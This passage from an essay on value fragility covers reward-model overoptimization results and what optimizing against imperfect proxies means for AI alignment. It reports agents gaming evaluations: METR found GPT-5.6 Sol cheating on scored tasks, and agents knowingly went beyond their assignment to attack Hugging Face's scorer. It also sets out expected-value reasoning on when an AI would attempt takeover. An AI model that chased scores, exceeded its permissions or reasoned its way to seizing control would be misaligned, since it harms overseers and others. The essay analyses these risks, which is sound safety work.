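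Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, systematically measured the effect of optimizing against an imperfect proxy. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. Then they optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

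At first, both scores rose. After a while the gold score levelled off and began to fall, although the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, a simple formula fits the gold score for best-of-n:

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Here α measures the early gain and β measures how quickly it fades. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at d = α/β, twice as far. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and found it still worked at 60,000.

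The decline with best-of-n can be very slow. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at about 1,400 samples and doesn't fall to zero until about 200 billion.

Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance and it exploited the proxy about as much. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable models always exploit a given proxy sooner, though it comes from only two sizes of model.

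The same pattern appears with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy is a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers. One model trained on medical questions reached a gold score of 31.2% on a different, harder set of health questions after about 240 steps. The gold score then fell while the proxy score rose to 72%. The final gap was 44 points, so the gold score ended at about 28%. In a similar test on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

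### How much optimization the data can support

Designers would like to know how far they can push a proxy before it stops helping. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from the amount of preference data. They treat the true scores of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons in the data, the average gain is at most

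σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term comes from a simple observation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of m draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. Data about more answers helps, but it helps less and less.

On this account, the safe amount of optimization grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Doubling M adds only about 0.7 to the KL divergence that designers can usefully allow. Designers starting with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion to double √(log M).

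Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score followed √(log M) closely. With the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, and the two were too close to distinguish in this test, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. So more data of this kind seems a slow way to make strong optimization safe. The experiments used a model's preferences rather than people's, and the theory assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another.

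An imperfect proxy need not eventually fail. For example, one that gives every answer ten points too many still ranks them perfectly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a similar example and cites work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that true quality may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimization selects, as in the theoretical results on linked errors. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) comes close to implying that every imperfect proxy must fail, because it describes optimization as systematically driving a model towards whatever its evaluator can't detect.

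These experiments also involve weaker and narrower optimization than the fragility thesis describes. Picking the best of 60,000 answers takes about 16 bits of selection, and a bad answer to a medical question doesn't change the rest of the world. The experiments support the claim that optimization can turn a good proxy into a poor one, but they can't show how much of the future's value would survive if an AI optimized everything.

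### Agents that went after the score

Two cases from 2026 involve more capable systems with more freedom to act. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. Its estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, over 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours if those attempts are left out. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust.

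The evaluators wanted the model to do the task, but the score measured whether it appeared to have done it. When weaker models appeared to have done the task, they usually had. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how the evaluators counted the cases where it appeared to have done the task but hadn't.

The other case is the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in July, during a test of their hacking skills. *METR's Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents couldn't pass honestly because their tasks turned out to be impossible. They recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway.

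This is good evidence that AI agents will sometimes go to great lengths for a proxy. It also weakens the hope that a modest goal guarantees modest behaviour. These agents did serious harm to other people's property while trying to get a passing grade, which is about as easy to satisfy as a goal can be. An agent with no other goal would have no use for a galaxy's resources.

Neither case shows what the agents valued for its own sake. An agent might attack a scorer because it wants high scores above all else, because training gave it a habit of looking for shortcuts, or because it wants to complete its assignment but has a distorted idea of what that involves. These motives would lead to very different futures if the agent had more power. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities more than its alignment, and noted that prompts and the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.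 METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Futures with many agents

Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, a reminder that the future may not belong to a single AI. Many people expect value to be less fragile if power stays divided among agents with different values. Carlsmith shares some of this intuition but hasn't found a strong argument for it.

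He asks about the case where none of the agents has your values. If one of them did, it would use its share of the power to promote those values, so you would unsurprisingly get something. Having many agents makes it more likely that one will share your values, but if value is fragile, that agent's values have to match yours almost exactly.

Another idea is that rivals stop each other from going to extremes. Perhaps the damage comes when an agent moves from 90% of what it could get to 99.9999%, and competition keeps everyone below 90%. Carlsmith couldn't think of a convincing example. An agent with rivals still does the best it can with the options it has. A looser idea is that it's healthy for different agents to have to live alongside each other. He finds this worth exploring, but it needs an explanation of why the result would be good for somebody whose values none of those agents share.

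There are also reasons to expect no improvement. Very capable agents might bargain and act like a single agent with a mixture of their goals. Or they might divide the universe, so that one fills its part with paperclips, another with staples and another with thumbtacks. To a human, this is no better than paperclips everywhere. Carlsmith doesn't assume that either outcome is the default.

The earlier example of ten goods suggests when having several AIs would help. Suppose ten AIs each control one unit of resources, and each leaves out a different good and divides its unit equally among the other nine. Every good then gets 1/9 of a unit from nine AIs, or one unit in total, which is the ideal division. If people can trade or move around and so enjoy all ten goods, the errors cancel out. But if each AI runs its own territory and nobody can leave, each territory lacks an essential good and is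 therefore worthless under the product rule. If all ten AIs leave out the same good, perhaps because their developers trained them in similar ways, having ten AIs is no better than having one.

One reply to Carlsmith was that agents might value each other's autonomy and want others to control their own part of the future. Values like that wouldn't be fragile in the same way, though it isn't clear how many agents would still hold them after long reflection.

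### The speed of correction

People will presumably be among the agents shaping the future for a while, and they can change AI systems they don't like. In her 2019 essay, Grace argued that if AI doesn't take over abruptly, the outcome depends on how strongly its faulty values push the world away from good futures compared with how strongly people can push back. In the longer run, she thought, it depends on whether people can correct those faults deeply enough before AI controls most decisions.

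Suppose AI systems make 1% of important decisions today and their share doubles every year. At that rate, they will make all important decisions in a little under seven years. If people remove 40% of the remaining error in the systems' values each year, about 3% of the original error will be left by then. If they remove only 10% a year, about half will be left. In that case, it would help if the AI systems' share doubled every two years instead, because people would have twice as long to work and could reduce the error to about a quarter of its original size.

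The danger in this comparison depends partly on policy, since governments and companies can affect how quickly they hand over decisions. But the calculation assumes that people can see the error and that AI systems keep accepting correction. The last 3% may also matter most, like the missing bytes in Arbital's example.

### What fragility adds to the case for a takeover

An AI that took control of the world would end this race. Carlsmith distinguishes three points where an argument about takeover might use fragility, and finds that fragility plays a very different role at each.

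The most familiar question is what happens after an AI takes over. If it optimizes the future for values slightly different from ours, fragility is the main reason to expect the result to be nearly worthless. Yudkowsky's original essay bears most directly on this question.

Fragility isn't needed to explain why an AI would take over if doing so were extremely easy. Let N be the value, by the AI's own standards, of the best future in which it doesn't try. Let T be the value of a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one, and p the chance of success. The AI gains by trying if

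p × T + (1 − p) × F > N

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at T = 1 and a failed one at F = 0. It should then attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success, p, is greater than N, the value it places on a future run by people. If that future would give the AI 99% of everything it could want, its values and ours are not fragile with respect to each other. But if it is 99.9% sure of success, it still expects to gain by trying to take over, just to get the last 1%. Carlsmith points out that even a very virtuous AI might have some reason to take control here, though it might do so legally and gently. Its virtue would prevent this only if the AI objected to taking over as such.

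When takeover is difficult, fragility matters a great deal because it affects how much the AI values a future optimized for human values. If slightly different values lead to very different ideal futures, the AI will find that future nearly worthless. N might then be 0.01, and the AI would gain by attempting takeover even with a 2% chance of success. If N is 0.99, it would need a chance above 99%. Fragility therefore makes conflict more likely by giving both sides more to lose.

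Scruples are also more likely to deter an AI from attempting a takeover if it is fairly content without one. Suppose it dislikes the lying and violence that a takeover would require, and this lowers T, the value it places on succeeding, from 1 to 0.95. If N, the value it places on not trying, is 0.99, it will never try. If N is 0.01, it needs only slightly better odds of success than before. If takeover is so easy that there are many ways to do it, the AI may find one that doesn't violate its scruples.

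Several things could make N higher or T lower. The human future might be a mixture of many people's projects rather than one ideal pursued to the limit. The AI might care mostly about the next few months, during which people won't have optimized much. If the AI needed a hundred other AI systems with different values to help it, it might get only a hundredth of what they gained.

People could also offer AI systems a share of the future, or care about what those systems want for its own sake. Promising 1% of the universe to an AI that wants as much as possible raises N only to 0.01. The same promise raises N to 0.99 for an AI that gets 99% of its utility from that share, which removes nearly all of its reason to fight. But this works only if the AI trusts the people making the promise. If it thinks they are only 50% likely to keep their word, and expects to get nothing otherwise, N is about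 0.5, and it would gain by attempting any takeover with a better than 50% chance of success.

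## How much of human value an acceptable future needs

An AI that would be content with 1% of the universe has little reason to fight for the rest, and the same may be true of people. The harm from a slightly wrong goal therefore depends partly on what people would accept. Writers on fragility have used at least three different standards for an acceptable future, often without saying which.

### Survival, a good life and the best future

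The least demanding standard is that people survive and keep control of their future. Yudkowsky uses something close to it in his later writing. By calling alignment lethally difficult, he says, he means that with current techniques, even "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1" is too much to ask. He isn't talking about matching a superintelligence to exact human values or getting it to argue well about moral dilemmas.

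People could also survive without keeping control. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on priorities for the long-term future, describes a misaligned AI that takes power and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves humans the way people have conserved giant pandas. The paper counts this as an existential catastrophe even though humans survive.

A more demanding standard is that the future should be good in the ordinary sense. The research group Forethought gives the example of a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happily on Earth or beyond it. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future without human values would fall far short of anything like this. The future he asked for was fairly modest: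 conscious beings who enjoy varied experiences, have more in their lives than pleasant feelings, and go on learning, discovering and choosing freely.

The most demanding standard requires a near-best future. Forethought measures value on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. It defines the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future scores at least 0.9 and a "mostly great" one at least 0.5. A future scores 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

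These fractions can be misleading, as one of the essay's writers acknowledged in a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. A future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value sounds barren, but our own world without any harm or pain might also achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Two people could therefore agree completely about what a future would be like, yet one could call it wonderful and the other a loss of nearly all value.

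The choice of standard also affects decisions. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, governments can eliminate a 1% risk of extinction by forming a strong world government, but its authoritarian control would permanently lower the value of the future by 5%. Someone who cares only about survival should support the world government, even though it reduces the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95, if survival without it is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0.

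The three standards would nearly coincide if almost every future were either close to the best or close to worthless. Bostrom has suggested something like this, reasoning that many sufficiently good civilizations might gradually approach the best path. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator who rules the world permanently and could make society anything from terrible to excellent. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it in case it changed their mind. If so, survival doesn't guarantee a good future, and a good future may stay far from the best.

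### Safe without being good

A comment on *On the fragility of values* points out that an "unfriendly" AI might be dangerous, or it might understand ethics well enough to be safe but not well enough to make the world much more enjoyable. The commenter thought that only the dangerous kind is a safety problem, and that people could give up some of the fun and build "boringly safe AIs".

Such an AI could lack many human values. A system that designs vaccines must not harm patients or deceive its users, but it doesn't need a view on how much variety an ideal civilization should have. People would keep deciding that for themselves.

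Carlsmith's 2025 essay about how human-like the motivations of safe AI need to be supports this lower standard, because he wants AI that follows instructions safely rather than AI whose ideal future people would enjoy. One AI might answer honestly because it cares about its users, and another because it has an odd attachment to accurate sentences. People could rely on either, as long as the odd attachment didn't lead to something terrible in a new situation.

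Yudkowsky recognizes the same alternative. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith quotes his distinction between a "Sovereign", an AI that people could safely let optimize all the galaxies without further input, and an AI that doesn't want exactly what people want but somehow doesn't kill them. A Sovereign has to want exactly what people would want on reflection. The second kind doesn't have to, but it does have to leave people in charge even though taking over would help it achieve almost any goal.

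A lower standard reduces how much an AI has to know about human values, but not how reliable it has to be. A boringly safe AI could often be wrong about art, but it would have to be right almost every time about whether to accept a shutdown. If AI systems make a million important decisions, each with an independent one in a million chance of ending human control, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%.

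### An AI that cares about people a little

People might survive an AI takeover if the AI cared about them slightly, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that slight care wouldn't be enough.

The case for hope is that people are cheap to keep. A common-sense utopia could fit around one star, and Forethought treats one star system as roughly one part in 10^22 of the resources humanity could eventually reach. Suppose an AI's utility is the share of those resources it uses for its own purposes, plus a bonus w if people flourish. If leaving people alone costs it a share c, it will do so whenever

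w > c

If c is only 10^-22, almost any concern for people is enough.

But c may be much larger at the beginning. An AI that has just taken over has few resources beyond Earth, and working around people could delay its expansion. If the delay made it lose a billionth of everything it could eventually reach, its concern for people would have to be 10 trillion times as strong as before to outweigh the loss.

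Even strong concern won't help if it is for the wrong thing. An AI might care about the survival of the human species, and a small captive population would satisfy it. Or it might care about something that only resembles human happiness and be able to produce that with fewer resources without people. So a smaller version of the fragility problem remains. The AI no longer needs to share all human values, but its concern has to be for people who live freely, not for an easier substitute.

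Carlsmith mentions a debate about whether misaligned AI systems would be nice enough to leave people a tiny part of the universe. He doesn't settle it but has some sympathy with Yudkowsky's pessimism. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to be so powerful that people will have nothing to trade and no way to defend themselves. AI systems with different goals might then make deals with each other and leave people out. Carlsmith concludes that goodness needs some power of its own, at least enough to protect itself, but needn't rule everything.

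A commenter on his essay agreed that people should expect poor treatment if every powerful agent is indifferent to them, but doubted that adding agents with different values always makes people worse off. If it did, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, yet few people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. The commenter thought that growth to 80 billion human-level agents, 90% of them AI systems, might also leave few people worse off.

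The commenter acknowledged that the comparison works only if AI systems join human society and don't form a coalition against it. It is a good reply to the idea that any difference in values is a threat, but it is less reassuring about an AI that could take over alone, because no new person has ever been able to do that.

### Whether people's ideal futures would suit each other

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith mainly applies the fragility argument to people, who may find each other's ideal futures nearly worthless.

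Some of Yudkowsky's examples suggest this. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy to repeat one perfect experience forever, or to feel as though they were making discoveries without actually making any. If they still felt the same way after long reflection, they would be little better than paperclip maximizers by Yudkowsky's standards.

Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They have similar minds, often move in the same circles, and agree about most everyday cases. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even classical utilitarians might disagree about which kind of pleasure is best.

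Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share stops in the middle of a city before ending at opposite sides of the map. Nearly every system approves of giving to charity and disapproves of robbing the poor. People learn morality from cases like these, so their agreement on such cases is little evidence of where each system would lead if someone followed it to the end.

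Taken to its limit, this reasoning would lead you to trust nobody but yourself with the future. You couldn't even trust the person you'll be next year, since a book or a love affair might have changed your values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and uses it to show that some part of the argument must be wrong.

People's values might converge if they thought long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Yudkowsky's own case for pessimism about AI counts against it, because he argues that failed predictions correct false beliefs but nothing similar corrects goals. Soares expects an AI's mind to be a tangle of motives whose final form depends on the details of how it resolves its inner conflicts, and human minds seem to be like this too. People start much closer to each other than to an AI, but nobody has shown that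 they start close enough to converge.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Convergence and Compromise* that if only a very specific set of values leads to a great future, the preferences humans share are probably too weak to lead everyone to that set. Something else would have to, such as much stronger arguments for the correct moral view than for any other, or a tendency for good experiences to make any mind that has them believe they are good. But these might also lead AI systems and aliens to the same view. It is therefore hard to believe both that the set must be very specific and that humans would all converge on it while AI systems would not. If a fairly wide range of values would lead to a great future, it is easier to believe that shared human nature is enough.

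People might instead settle for shares of the universe. An equal split among 100 groups would work like the promise of 1% to an AI. It would give people whose wants are easy to satisfy nearly everything they want, but would give very little to people who always want more.

Trade can improve on an equal split. If one group cares mostly about preserving Earth and another about settling distant galaxies, each can have almost everything it wants. But a group that cares about all suffering, wherever it happens, can't ignore what others do with their shares. Trade also allows extortion, since a group could threaten to create things that others hate unless they meet its demands. Moorhouse and MacAskill think partial agreement combined with trade is a more plausible route to a great future than full convergence, but they see such threats as a serious danger.

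*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that moral trade matters only if some people have both the correct moral views and significant power, which may be unlikely. This objection is reasonable if the aim is a near-best future, but it matters much less if people just want to live good lives alongside others who disagree with them, as they already do. Carlsmith notes that societies have never depended on everyone having the same values. They rely partly on checks and balances, which keep anyone from holding absolute power.

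Fragility may also be weaker than its defenders claim. Carlsmith thinks many people would create futures far better than one full of paperclips, even if they optimized the galaxies for their own values. If he is right, strong optimization doesn't always turn a slight difference in values into a disaster. That would be some evidence about AI too, but limited evidence, because an AI's values might differ from a person's in ways that no two people's values do. His claim is also a judgement about imagined futures rather than an observation.

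### A narrow target even without misaligned AI

In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that people could easily miss a near-best future even if no AI ever turned against them. They consider the futures humanity might reach if it survives and nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best one. They conclude that very few of these futures would achieve even half of the best feasible value.

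The mistakes they have in mind could occur in a society where everyone is rich and content. For example, a small population might live wonderfully and never notice that it could have created trillions more happy lives. People might treat conscious software as property, or they might give it votes and soon lose control of their society to it. They might fill the universe with blissful minds that know nothing and have no friends. But if happiness is all that matters, filling the universe with scholars and artists instead would be a terrible waste. In many such cases, no option is safe on every reasonable moral view.

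Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with grave injustices, such as slavery, that many of them didn't recognize as wrong. They add that the present looks like a moral catastrophe from many points of view. Someone who cares about animals will think of factory farms, while many religious believers will think of how many people follow the wrong faith or none. These views can't all be right, but if any of them is, most people today are making a serious mistake.

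To show how a single flaw could undo so much, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as a product of several factors, the rule under which a single missing good ruined everything in the earlier comparison. Their toy model has five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Forethought gives these results:

- The average future scores about 0.03, which is (1/2)^5.
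- A future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034.
- A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48.

The essay defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile, which scores about 0.64 in the model. Only about 0.6% of the model's futures score at least half that.

The result depends heavily on the factors being independent. Suppose instead that all five are always equal, so a society does equally well at everything. Each factor still averages 0.5, but the average future now scores about 0.17, and about 13% of futures achieve at least half the value of the best one. MacAskill has made the same point about correlation. This suggests that anything that helps a society get many questions right together, such as better public debate, could be worth more than fixing any one mistake.

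### Objections to the narrow target

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the toy model multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so its result can never be negative, although some futures would be worse than extinction. People might spread wild animals across the galaxy and multiply their suffering, or create vast numbers of digital minds and mistreat them. Increasing humanity's power could then make things worse. This is a fault in the toy model, though Moorhouse and MacAskill consider futures of negative value elsewhere in the essay.

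The same critic thinks they understate what follows from their model. If there were hundreds of factors, the average future would have almost none of the possible value, and improving the future might be astronomically more important than ensuring that humanity survives.

Another reader concluded nearly the opposite, that people should concentrate on possible worlds where value is less fragile and a success would secure most of it. With 100 factors, the average score is 2^-100, or about 10^-30, so raising one factor from 0.5 to 1 doubles the score but still leaves it at almost nothing. MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. If there are only about five, a society might get four right by itself, and help with the fifth could make a very large difference.

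Neither side can say how many factors there are. The number depends partly on how one describes them, since "treating digital minds well" could be one factor or ten. Because the model's practical implications change so much with this number, it is useful for showing how value could be lost, but not for estimating how much we should expect to lose.

A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* questions whether any of this matters yet, arguing that people need to solve alignment and make sure that well-meaning people control the resulting AI, whatever the best future turns out to be. Those people could then take as long as they needed to answer the moral questions. The reply was that the questions do matter now, but the work is exploratory and it is unclear how much it can achieve. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill regards this uncertainty as the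 strongest argument against his approach. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, rather than for one particular ideal.

This proposal is similar to the commenter's. Both leave the hardest moral questions for later, so both depend on people keeping the ability to change course. They differ mainly on how likely well-meaning people are to use the extra time well.

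### Moral views that make the target wide or narrow

The size of the target also depends on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice as many good lives are always twice as good. Forethought estimates that people could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on this view an ideal civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. To get close to the best feasible value, a civilization would also have to use its resources in almost the best possible way. If the best use produces 100 times as much value as ordinary happy lives, a universe full of ordinary happy lives achieves only 1% of the best feasible value.

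Other views set an upper limit on value. For example, suppose x units of good things are worth

f(x) = x / (1 + x)

which gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it. If one unit is a common-sense utopia around a single star, this already achieves half of the possible value. A second unit adds only a third as much as the first.

But if the limit applies to the whole universe, the good things in distant alien civilizations count too. If they already amount to 1,000 units, humanity's second unit is worth 99.8% as much as its first, because a small section of a curve is almost a straight line. In practice, this view is therefore linear and makes the target just as narrow.

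The limit could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. The result then depends on whether one adds up good and bad things separately. Suppose people fill 10^22 star systems with good things and one with equally bad things. Counted separately, the future is worth

f(10^22) − f(1) ≈ 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

One bad star system cancels half the value of everything else. An equally small share of the world's present wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent. But if one subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, the future is worth almost exactly 1.

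| How a moral view counts value | What a mostly great future requires |
|---|---|
| Without limit, in proportion to resources | Nearly all resources in nearly the best use |
| Limited across the whole universe | In practice, the same |
| Limited for humanity, good and bad counted separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| Limited for humanity, bad subtracted from good first | A surplus of good over bad as large as one common-sense utopia |

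Only the last view makes the target wide, and Forethought finds it implausible. On that view, if a million galaxies of bad things exactly balanced the good things elsewhere, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the future mostly great. And if the worst futures are far worse than the best are good, even a tiny risk of them could make extinction look preferable.

These conclusions are strange, but so is the linear view's implication that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Forethought acknowledges that this can seem fanatical. Readers assessing the argument for a narrow target therefore have to choose which strange conclusion to accept, and someone who is more confident that common-sense utopia is excellent than that any of these formulas is right could reasonably refuse to choose.

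If you are unsure which view is right, the answer depends on how you weigh them against each other. In one of Forethought's examples, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones. If you give each view a third of your confidence, the average is about 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. But this assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on every view. Forethought prefers methods that give more weight to the unbounded view, which lower common-sense utopia's average.

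### Whether alien values might be worthwhile

All these standards rely on human judgement, and some people find that parochial. A civilization of beings nothing like us might find great value in its own goals, so perhaps people shouldn't try to make the future serve human goals. Yudkowsky raises this cosmopolitan objection near the start of *Value is Fragile*. He once believed something like it, having grown up on science fiction in which the villains enslave aliens and machines for being different.

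His answer, that the wish for many kinds of minds is itself a human value, also explains why the objection seems attractive. People who try to be cosmopolitan give up only the goals that look obviously human. When they picture an alien future, they imagine strange worlds they could learn to appreciate and don't think of an unconscious machine that turns everything into paperclips.

This reply is strong against someone who thinks that any future would be fine, but weaker against someone who agrees that cosmopolitanism is a human value and thinks that many alien futures would satisfy it. The origin of a value doesn't determine how demanding it is. A love of music is human too, yet it extends to countless pieces that nobody has written. A future of aliens who had friendships and enjoyed exploring, but had no sense of humour, might easily be good by ordinary standards.

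An AI's values could also fall somewhere between a human's and a paperclip maximizer's. If an AI replaced humanity and lived a rich conscious life, its future might be worth a lot. Forethought defines extinction to exclude cases where a morally valuable successor replaces humanity. The three standards therefore aren't strictly ordered, because a future could in principle be good, or even near-best, without any people in it. That possibility would be little comfort to the people the AI replaced. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI would have experiences, either.
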